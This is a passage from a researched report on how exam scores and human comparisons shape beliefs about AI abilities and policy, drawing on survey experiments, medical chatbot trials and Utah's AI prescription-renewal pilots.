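|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest items | about 90% | about 80% | about 85% |
| Hardest items | about 65% | about 80% | about 30% |

Participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points for every 10 percentage points of human difficulty (a coefficient of −0.32), though the correct adjustment was roughly zero. When predicting a person, they lowered their estimate by 6 or 7 points (−0.65).

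Participants' average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they overestimated its performance on easy items and underestimated it on hard ones. An exam score gives only the total, so knowing ChatGPT's score would not have corrected these errors.

The smaller adjustment for ChatGPT has two possible explanations. People may have only partly believed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, or they may have fully believed it but thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than most people. Dreyfuss and Raux favour the second explanation, at least in part. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the coefficient was −0.35, close to the figure for ChatGPT, as if everyone else had treated ChatGPT like a very strong student. This evidence is only suggestive, because anyone whose estimates are high on average must have given fairly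 high estimates for hard items too, which flattens the slope whatever the person was thinking.

Participants reasonably relied on how hard tasks were for people, because they knew little about how ChatGPT worked and had no better clue. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this projection as a result of limited information more than as a simple bias.

### Why success on a hard item raises beliefs most

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people judge an AI with the model that test designers use for students. In this model, each student has a single level of ability and each question has a single level of difficulty. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty.

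Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong students get 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 10%. A right answer to an easy item raises the chance that the student is strong only from 50% to 55%. A right answer to a hard item raises it to 86%, because strong students are six times as likely to get one right. A wrong answer is stronger evidence when the item is easy, lowering the chance to 9%, compared with 31% for a hard item.

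This reasoning works for students. To apply it to an AI, a person also has to decide how hard each item is for the AI, and Dreyfuss and Raux write that guess as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for AI = w × difficulty for people + (1 − w) × actual difficulty for AI

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. If an item has a difficulty of 90 for people and 20 for an AI, someone with a w of 0.5 will treat its difficulty for the AI as 55. Anyone with a w above zero will see an AI's success on an item that people find hard as evidence of high ability. But ChatGPT's results were about the same at every level of human difficulty, so its success on a hard item was no more informative than its success on an easy one.

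To test whether people update in this way, Dreyfuss and Raux asked participants to estimate the chance that ChatGPT had solved one of the hardest items. They then revealed its result on a different item and asked again. They randomised whether that item was easy or hard and whether ChatGPT had got it right. After a success, estimates rose more if the item was hard. The regression results imply a gap of about 13 percentage points between a typical hard success and a typical easy one. After a failure, estimates fell more if the item was easy, but the implied gap was only about 5 points.

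Passing a famous professional exam is about as difficult an achievement as an AI company can announce, so the result supports the tutor's guess that GPT-4's bar exam score impressed people because of the exam's reputation. Projection also explains why silly mistakes attract attention. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but could not count the letter r in "strawberry". A reader who projects will overrate the system after the first story and underrate it after the second.

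The 13-point figure supports only limited conclusions. Participants updated only their predictions about hard items, because their estimates for easy ones were already near 100%. Some may have reasoned that a system that solves one hard problem can probably solve another, without concluding anything about its general ability. The experiment also covered only school mathematics, so it did not test whether people who see a system pass a law exam infer that it can run a company or hack into one.

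### Choosing between a person and an AI

People might drop these assumptions once they have watched an AI at work. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI, and see whether the one they chose had solved it. Half the problems were easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. At the end, each participant decided whether a person or the AI should do ten more problems of each kind.

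The best choice is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which yields 14.4 right answers out of 20 on average. Someone who projects will struggle to settle on this split, because after seeing the AI beat people at hard problems, they conclude that it has more ability and expect it to win at easy problems too. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, a person who projects fully never settles on using the AI for only one kind of problem. As the AI in the model improves over time, such a person starts using it later than they should and then uses it for too much.

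The experimenters varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants saw an AI named "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared on screen as if someone were typing them. Others saw a "black box" that the instructions described without any human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave every problem to the AI, compared with 15% in the black box group. Fewer participants made the best choice with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

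These percentages come from only 59 and 58 people, so the true reduction in over-adoption could be from about 4 to 35 percentage points. In an earlier round with 309 people, over-adoption was also lower with the black box, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many of those people had misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later group. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the reduction in over-adoption remained after adjustment for this.

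Over-adoption did little harm in this case. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2 right answers instead of 14.4, while giving everything to people yields only 10.1. The harm would be greater where the AI's weak spot was worse or its errors did more damage.

Ranking an AI among law graduates also presents it in human terms, and may well encourage the same all-or-nothing judgment. This is an extrapolation, because Dreyfuss and Raux changed the AI's name and manner but not how its test results were described.

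### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested projection with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData.org. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated all of these answers as equally useless, but only some of the misunderstandings were ones a reasonable person might make. In the researchers' example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat doesn't help, but it is a more human mistake than recommending baby food.

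Unreasonable mistakes by the chatbot Dewey reduced parents' belief in its performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) went on to use it. Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so its unreasonable mistakes were discouraging people from using a good tool.

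If people judge dangerous abilities in the same way, a system that makes ridiculous errors will seem harmless even when it is good at finding software flaws. But the parents were deciding whether to trust a chatbot, and nobody asked them whether they feared it.

### How far one result spreads

Someone who hears that an AI has passed a law exam might revise their opinion of just its legal knowledge, or of all its abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how widely people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers call the pattern of revisions the human generalization function.

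The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects ranging from law and literature to logical puzzles. People usually didn't revise their estimates when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the questions in the later rounds. They collected 18,972 examples. The small model could predict fairly well when people would revise, so the revisions followed some consistent pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects when they think the abilities involved go together, as with mathematics and physics.

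People can get worse results from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, and its users work this out and ask it only arithmetic questions. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable calculus. Its users see how good it is and ask it questions in all three subjects. If they ask the same number in each, the second model gets 67% of its questions right, while the first gets 100%.

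Something similar happened when the researchers compared real models. Larger models did better on the questions people trusted them with when mistakes had minor consequences. But when the stakes were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than smaller ones, because a short interaction had made people overconfident.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, by Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), at first seems to contradict the finding that people rarely generalise. In January 2023, 203 people answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers analysed these estimates with item response theory, a statistical method that infers test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. They used it to infer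 perceived rather than actual ability and difficulty.

Kelly and colleagues chose AI models whose accuracy in each topic was close to that of the human partners. Participants who got no feedback still thought that the AI had beaten them by 3.0 questions out of 12 on average, while those judging another person thought that person had beaten them by only 0.8. Those judging the AI also expected its performance to vary less from one type of problem to another. Participants who saw the real scores after every set adjusted quickly, but even after 16 sets they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

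The two studies are consistent if people already expect AI to be good at most things and see little reason to change that view when it gets one more question right. A bar exam result could then mainly affect beliefs about related abilities, such as legal research, and do little to change beliefs about hacking or biology. An exam score may affect beliefs about a wider range of abilities than a single answer does, because it summarises hundreds of answers and comes from a well-known exam, but Vafa and colleagues did not test whole exams.

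People also have trouble predicting what an AI will choose when there is no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants expected a generative AI to share their preferences about as much as they expected other people to, but their predictions about the AI were considerably less accurate.

People also judge uplift poorly, even in everyday tasks. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) reports that participants expected an AI's help to save them 68.5 seconds per task. It actually saved 26 seconds on difficult tasks and made no detectable difference on easy ones. Anyone who reads about a high exam score and imagines how much the system would help a criminal is making a similar estimate with less information.

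### Old models and newer readers

The AI models in these studies are long out of date. Kelly and colleagues used question-answering systems from before ChatGPT became popular, Dreyfuss and Raux used GPT-3.5, and Vafa and colleagues tested models up to GPT-4. ChatGPT's flat 82% in mathematics describes one old model, and the finding that larger models did worse when mistakes had serious consequences depended on where those particular models failed. The leading models of 2026 would probably get nearly all of the school items right, so someone who still expected 65% on the hardest ones would be further off than in 2023.

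The findings about people don't depend on how good the models were. Participants expected AI to struggle where people struggle, took more notice of success on hard tasks than on easy ones, and rarely generalised between unrelated subjects. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, participants thought the model was hypothetical. But most of the participants answered in 2023, when many had barely used a chatbot. Several years of watching AI succeed and fail in unexpected places may have taught them to rely less on human performance when predicting what AI can do.

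The Vietnamese exam results showed that, even in models after GPT-3.5, what is hard for AI still differs from what is hard for people. If people still use human difficulty to predict how AI will perform, they are still misjudging its abilities.

### From beliefs about AI to demands for policy

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the claim that people will demand action if they think powerful AI is close. Their experiment, published in The Journal of Politics and summarised in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), involved 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date.

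Support for government responses, such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation, hardly differed between the groups. Even people who had read that the change was two years away did not want noticeably more from government. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing their jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more believable.

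That explanation limits what the experiment can show about policy. People's own estimates of when AI would take over jobs barely changed, so most of them seem not to have accepted the forecasts, and the experiment cannot show what would have followed if they had. The result does suggest that alarming announcements are easy to disregard, which would also apply to announcements about exam scores.

A larger experiment found that political statements about AI can change people's policy preferences. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised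 that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

The statements also included policy promises, so some readers may have been agreeing with a politician's proposal without changing their view of AI. Support for particular measures only loosely matched the arguments. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education.

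About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement reduced people's willingness to sign by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties have said so little about AI. Discussing AI changes opinions but leads few people to act, and it brings optimists and pessimists closer together, which is of little use to a party looking for an issue that divides voters.

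Menon and Zhang divided a much smaller sample among four groups, so they could have missed an effect of a few points. The treatments also differed. One experiment gave people a date, and the other gave them an argument about winners and losers, which may be more persuasive.

Battiston and colleagues also describe an experiment that more closely resembles showing people a test result. Anelli and co-authors (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most common core task in their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Evidence of AI's ability can therefore influence what people want from government, at least when it concerns their own work. However, a video of an AI doing someone's job is much more direct evidence than an exam percentile, and a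 bar exam result would probably feel more relevant to a lawyer than to a plumber.

Surveys also connect fear of AI with support for regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with randomised features (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, as unpredictable or as likely to affect them personally. The researchers did not randomise those beliefs, so the link might run in either direction or reflect a third factor, such as a general distrust of new technology.

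### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

An exam score measures what an AI can do now, while the case for acting urgently often rests on what it will be able to do in a few years. Two surveys from August 2026 suggest that people can agree about AI's current abilities and still disagree widely about its future ones. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked mostly the same questions of US adults and staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the research. Among the adults, 39% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

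Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes surveys of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. Both groups said when AI could match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Their answers about the present were similar, but their predictions for the future differed.

Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ mainly in their experience of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of US adults said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less. The groups seemed to have similar theories of the economy. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength.

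Anthropic's staff are not neutral forecasters, since they chose to work at an AI company and may profit from its success. The public sample came from an online panel, and the analysis left out the 12 to 21% who answered "don't know" to a given question, an option the staff didn't have. When the polling company repeated the survey with other adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39% to 44%, so the public figure isn't very stable. These limitations don't come close to explaining the gap of about 50 points between the staff and the public.

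If the disagreement is about the rate of progress, another high exam score will not settle it, since both sides can accept the score and still draw different conclusions about 2030. Scores from comparable tests over several years would be more relevant. Beyond this one company, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes wide gaps between AI experts and the general public on employment, the economy and healthcare.

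### Which risks people have in mind

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that losing jobs to AI was the most common fear about AI in every state. Overall, 64% of people held this fear. The second most common was dependence on AI for thinking, at 56%.

Jobs also seem to be a better subject for a campaign than catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Three of the four researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they want the public to press for regulation. They therefore have an interest in learning which messages work, but also in finding one that does.

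Someone who reads that an AI has outscored most would-be lawyers can easily picture a lawyer out of work, but a cyberattack is harder to imagine. Exam scores might therefore increase demand for retraining or limits on automation without much changing views on dangerous capabilities. The existing experiments are consistent with this but cannot confirm it, because none of them showed people an AI's exam score and then asked about policy.

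### An experiment on exam framing

*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) is a registered survey experiment at Cornell University, with a planned 1,500 participants and fieldwork in June 2026. It measures support for AI regulation, among other outcomes, but does not show participants any exam results. Participants watch a short video about how technology can replace human labour, how it can make workers more productive, or an unrelated idea in economics. Some also read about who owns the assets that AI may make more valuable, and some get a reminder of recent advances in AI before each question. The registry entry contains no findings yet.

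An experiment on exam framing would describe the same performance in different ways. One group would read a current model's percentile among human candidates. A second would read only the share of questions it answered correctly. A third would read the percentile along with the results of tests of autonomy and dangerous capabilities, and a control group would read nothing about the model. The difference between the first two groups would show the effect of comparing the model with people. The difference between the first and third would show whether adding the other test results, which exam reports usually leave out, changes people's views.

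All the participants would then predict how the model does on a list of tasks for which the researchers already have results. The list should include professional questions, tasks any child can do, long unsupervised projects, and attempts to break into a computer network. By comparing the predictions with the results, the researchers could tell whether a percentile makes people overestimate the model, underestimate it, or do both on different tasks, as people did with ChatGPT and school mathematics.

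Participants would then answer questions about how likely various harms are and what government should do, how soon and at what cost. Half should answer the policy questions before predicting the model's weaknesses, because making those predictions might itself make people more sceptical. Giving participants a real choice, such as whether to send a message to a representative, would help distinguish opinions from action. The researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, since the effects of most headlines fade quickly.

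The experiment would need nearly 800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as that of the pessimistic statement, which was 6.7 percentage points from a starting level of 64%. Detecting an effect of 3 points, which is more plausible for a single sentence about an exam, would take about 4,000 per group.

An experiment on how the public interprets AI test results should also include a separate sample of legislators and their staff, since they write the laws. In the seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs were less inclined than others to prioritize safety over innovation. Legislators and their staff are probably more like that group than like the average voter, and many of them have taken a bar exam. They might be more impressed by an AI that passes it, or more aware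 of how little the exam has to do with practicing law.

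## Medical licensing exams and permission to practise

AI systems began reaching passing scores on US medical licensing questions about three years before any US state let one make prescribing decisions. In between, researchers measured how much chatbots help people who ask about symptoms. Medicine therefore offers evidence on how well exam results predict performance in ordinary use, and on whether they influenced the people who grant permission to practise.

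Candidates pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) with roughly 60% of answers right. In December 2022, Tiffany Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT had scored at or near that level on sample questions from all three parts, excluding questions with images. The same month, Google researchers reported that Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose language model, had scored 67.6% on a benchmark of USMLE-style questions. Their medical adaptation of it, Med-PaLM, scored 67.2%. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% the following May, and in August 2025 the company OpenEvidence announced a perfect score. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes current models' licensing exam scores as near-perfect. The exam is now saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for it to distinguish between them.

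### What a licence requires besides the exam

Medical students take the first two parts of the USMLE, on basic science and clinical knowledge, before they graduate. Most take the third early in residency, the paid training in which senior doctors supervise them. For a licence, states require a medical degree and at least a year of residency as well as passes in all three parts. Family doctors usually complete three years of residency. Supervisors have therefore watched doctors treat patients for years before those doctors practise alone.

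Until 2020, candidates also had to question and examine actors playing patients. The exam's organisers suspended that part during the pandemic and abolished it in 2021. Medical schools and residency programmes are now left to check those skills, but an AI that passes the remaining parts of the exam has not been through either.

Taking a patient's history is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched their final diagnosis. An exam question supplies the history, including the symptoms that matter, because no candidate could answer it otherwise.

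### The Oxford trial

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a randomised trial with colleagues at Oxford to test what happens when the patient has to supply those facts (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). They recruited 1,298 people online, chosen to match the demographics of UK adults. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios covering ten medical conditions. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath.

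Each participant had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine.

When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time. The gap was much smaller for choosing the right action. The models alone did so about 56% of the time and people using them about 44%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

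The large gap is therefore on the task that most resembles an exam question. Even without a user, the models were mediocre at the decision that matters more to a patient, and a reader who knew only their exam results would not have expected that.

The control group's results are at least as important, because they show whether the chatbots helped. People who used search engines named the condition more than 40% of the time, significantly more often than people who used chatbots. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do. Three models that gave the right answer on their own in 19 cases out of 20 provided no measurable benefit to the public, and they seem to have made people somewhat worse at diagnosis.

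### Where the information went missing

Participants sometimes left out information the model needed. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, though the full scenario pointed to gallstones. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from omissions of this kind. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, according to Nature Asia (2026). If the estimate comes from those 30, the true share could be between about a third and two thirds.

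Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the same bleed on the brain to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had, and GPT-4o correctly told them to get help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested it could be a migraine and advised resting in a dark room. An exam question about this condition would almost certainly mention the sudden onset, because doctors learn to look for it.

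Participants also missed information in the chatbots' replies. The replies often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis. The 34.5% figure therefore measures how often participants ended up with the right answer, and the chatbots must have mentioned it somewhat more often than that.

Users do not deserve all the blame for this. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but doctors ask about what is missing. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* suggests that language models are poor at asking because they are trained to continue text, which does not teach them to notice missing information. This is plausible, but the Oxford trial did not test it.

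The participants were also only acting as patients, so real patients could do better or worse than they did. A person with real gallstones knows where it hurts without checking a scenario, but may be frightened or in too much pain to type.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, and no repeat with 2026 models seems to have been published. Outdated models are a common problem in medical trials of language models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, analysed 11,628 publications on language models in medicine and found only 84 randomised trials. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updates.

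The lag came mostly from researchers' choice of model rather than from slow research, since trials of model families still in development were about as up to date as other kinds of study. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT accounted for much of the lag.

A test of a newer product suggests that better models still misjudge urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer version of its chatbot, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses to 60 cases written by clinicians. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. No human users took part, so patients' poor descriptions of their symptoms cannot explain these errors. However, the researchers designed the cases as a stress test, and the error rate among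 ordinary users could be much lower.

Studies in which the chatbot leads the conversation are more encouraging. At a clinic in Boston, 98 real patients talked to Google's medical chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With only 98 patients, that result is compatible with up to about 3% of chats needing to be stopped. The study also had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

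In a larger study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google's health app offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two agents that followed set steps to prepare them for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more thorough and better suited to the patient than the chatbot's, and about equally safe. This is good evidence that the design of the conversation affects its quality. The reported outcomes were clinicians' ratings and how prepared the patients felt, so the study doesn't show that anyone got a better diagnosis.

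The user's training may matter even more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with access chose the correct diagnosis, and none of those without access did.

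The cases differed from those in the Oxford trial, so the percentages are not comparable, but the results point in the opposite direction. Medical students know which findings to report and can recognise a bad suggestion. It would also be wrong to conclude from the Oxford trial that chatbots know little medicine, and that error would be serious where the concern is misuse by an expert.

The size of the gap thus depends on the task, the system and the user, and cannot be determined from an exam score alone. For members of the public using models from late 2024, it was about 60 points on diagnosis and 12 on what to do next. It is probably smaller for systems that take a proper history, and trained users can benefit greatly from a model.

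### A bill to let AI prescribe

In January 2025, David Schweikert, a Republican congressman from Arizona, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*. US law lets only licensed practitioners prescribe drugs. The bill would let an AI system count as one if the state concerned authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had approved, cleared or authorised it.

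The bill's text is very short and does not say which drugs an AI could prescribe, in what settings, or whether a physician would have to review the prescriptions. Physicians told Medscape that it "seems premature", according to an article that the Office of Rep. David Schweikert republished as *A bill that could let AI prescribe drugs* (2025). By April 2026 the bill had no cosponsors and had not moved since it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 238*.

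Neither of the bill's two conditions involves an exam. Schweikert introduced a version of it in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the later run of high scores cannot have given him the idea. Despite those scores, no other member of the House had signed on by 2026.

### Utah's pilots

Utah acted without waiting for Congress. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for companies that want to test new technology. On 6 January 2026 the state announced what it called the first US programme to let an AI take part legally in medical decisions about renewing prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*). The AI belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company.

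Doctronic's system can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It cannot issue a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The chatbot asks patients about their medical history and checks a national pharmacy database to confirm that they have a valid prescription. It passes anything unusual to a doctor.

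Oversight loosens in stages. According to the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, a physician approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) reports a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 decisions in each class of drug.

In October the state added three more pilots, covering acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions, though only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, *Utah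 approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

These stages are much more like a residency than an exam. Supervisors watch the system do the job with real patients and give it more independence as its record grows. That independence also covers only one narrow task, whereas a medical licence covers nearly everything a doctor might do.

But reviewing a few hundred patients can reliably reveal only common mistakes. If an AI makes a dangerous error with one patient in 100, the chance that none occurs among Doctronic's first 250 patients is about 8%, so the reviewers would very probably see at least one. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none is 78% after 250 patients and 29% after 1,250. At that rate, the chance of seeing none among Nolla's first 500 patients is 61%, though the wrong acne cream will rarely do much harm.

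The early evidence is favourable but limited. About three months after launch, the state's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no serious safety incidents. In Doctronic's own analyses, disagreements between the AI and the supervising clinicians posed at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system had found possible vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit. Physicians were still authorising every renewal, so these results mostly reflect the combined performance of the AI and its supervisors.

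Many doctors thought even this was too fast. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately and objected that nobody had consulted it. Its members warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and none is a doctor. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

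### What persuaded the regulators

Exam results do not seem to have influenced Utah's decision much. The state publicly justified it by saying that renewals take up clinicians' time and that delays leave patients without their drugs. Doctronic's evidence of performance was a comparison with physicians, not an exam. The company said that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported.

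That figure reflects the job better than a USMLE score does, but it could also mislead. The hard part of renewing prescriptions is spotting the occasional patient who should not get another supply. If doctors would refuse one request in 100, a program that approved every request would agree with them 99% of the time but miss every patient who should be refused. The staged reviews are better evidence, provided that someone counts the missed refusals separately.

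In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also considered whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health records. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages of access against how much information US clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison with humans is fairer than an exam percentile because it concerns the same task. The question of access also bears on the weakness that the Oxford trial exposed, because a system without the records depends more on what the patient remembers to mention.

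Three years of headlines about AI passing medical exams may still have made officials more willing to consider an application like Doctronic's, but nobody has measured this effect. The permission came long after AI first passed such exams, and it began with repeats of prescriptions that a doctor had already written, which counts against a strong effect.

Researchers have often used the exam results to argue for caution. Both the Oxford team and *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cite the high scores to show how little they guarantee. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". He and other experts do not oppose AI prescribing, but they want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, who go through years of testing and training first.

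On this evidence, the exam comparison probably did little to make prescribing policy more permissive. It may have more influence where no regulator's approval is needed, such as when people decide whether to trust ChatGPT's answers to health questions. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million such questions a day, according to Science News, and the people asking them are more likely to have heard that it passed a medical exam than that it did worse than a search engine in a trial.

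Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. These bills could give exams a direct role for the first time, because a legislature that copies the requirements for doctors would start with a test on which the leading models can already get nearly perfect scores.

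## Humanity's Last Exam and reports that AI is failing

As AI models reach top scores on exams like the medical licensing exam, researchers write harder ones. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, released it in January 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that the best models of the time got fewer than one question in ten right. *Nature* published a revised account a year later as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

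GPT-4's bar exam percentile made the model look better than it was because of the candidates OpenAI compared it with. Humanity's Last Exam has the opposite bias because of how its organisers chose the questions.

### Choosing questions that models fail

Nearly 1,000 people, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors of the paper. One question is to translate a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone, and another is how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Every question has a short answer that a computer can check, and 24% are multiple choice with at least five options. The organisers banned open-ended questions and anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

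Writers had to test each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, before submitting it. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test. Reviewers and organisers then reduced these to the 2,500 public questions and a smaller private set.

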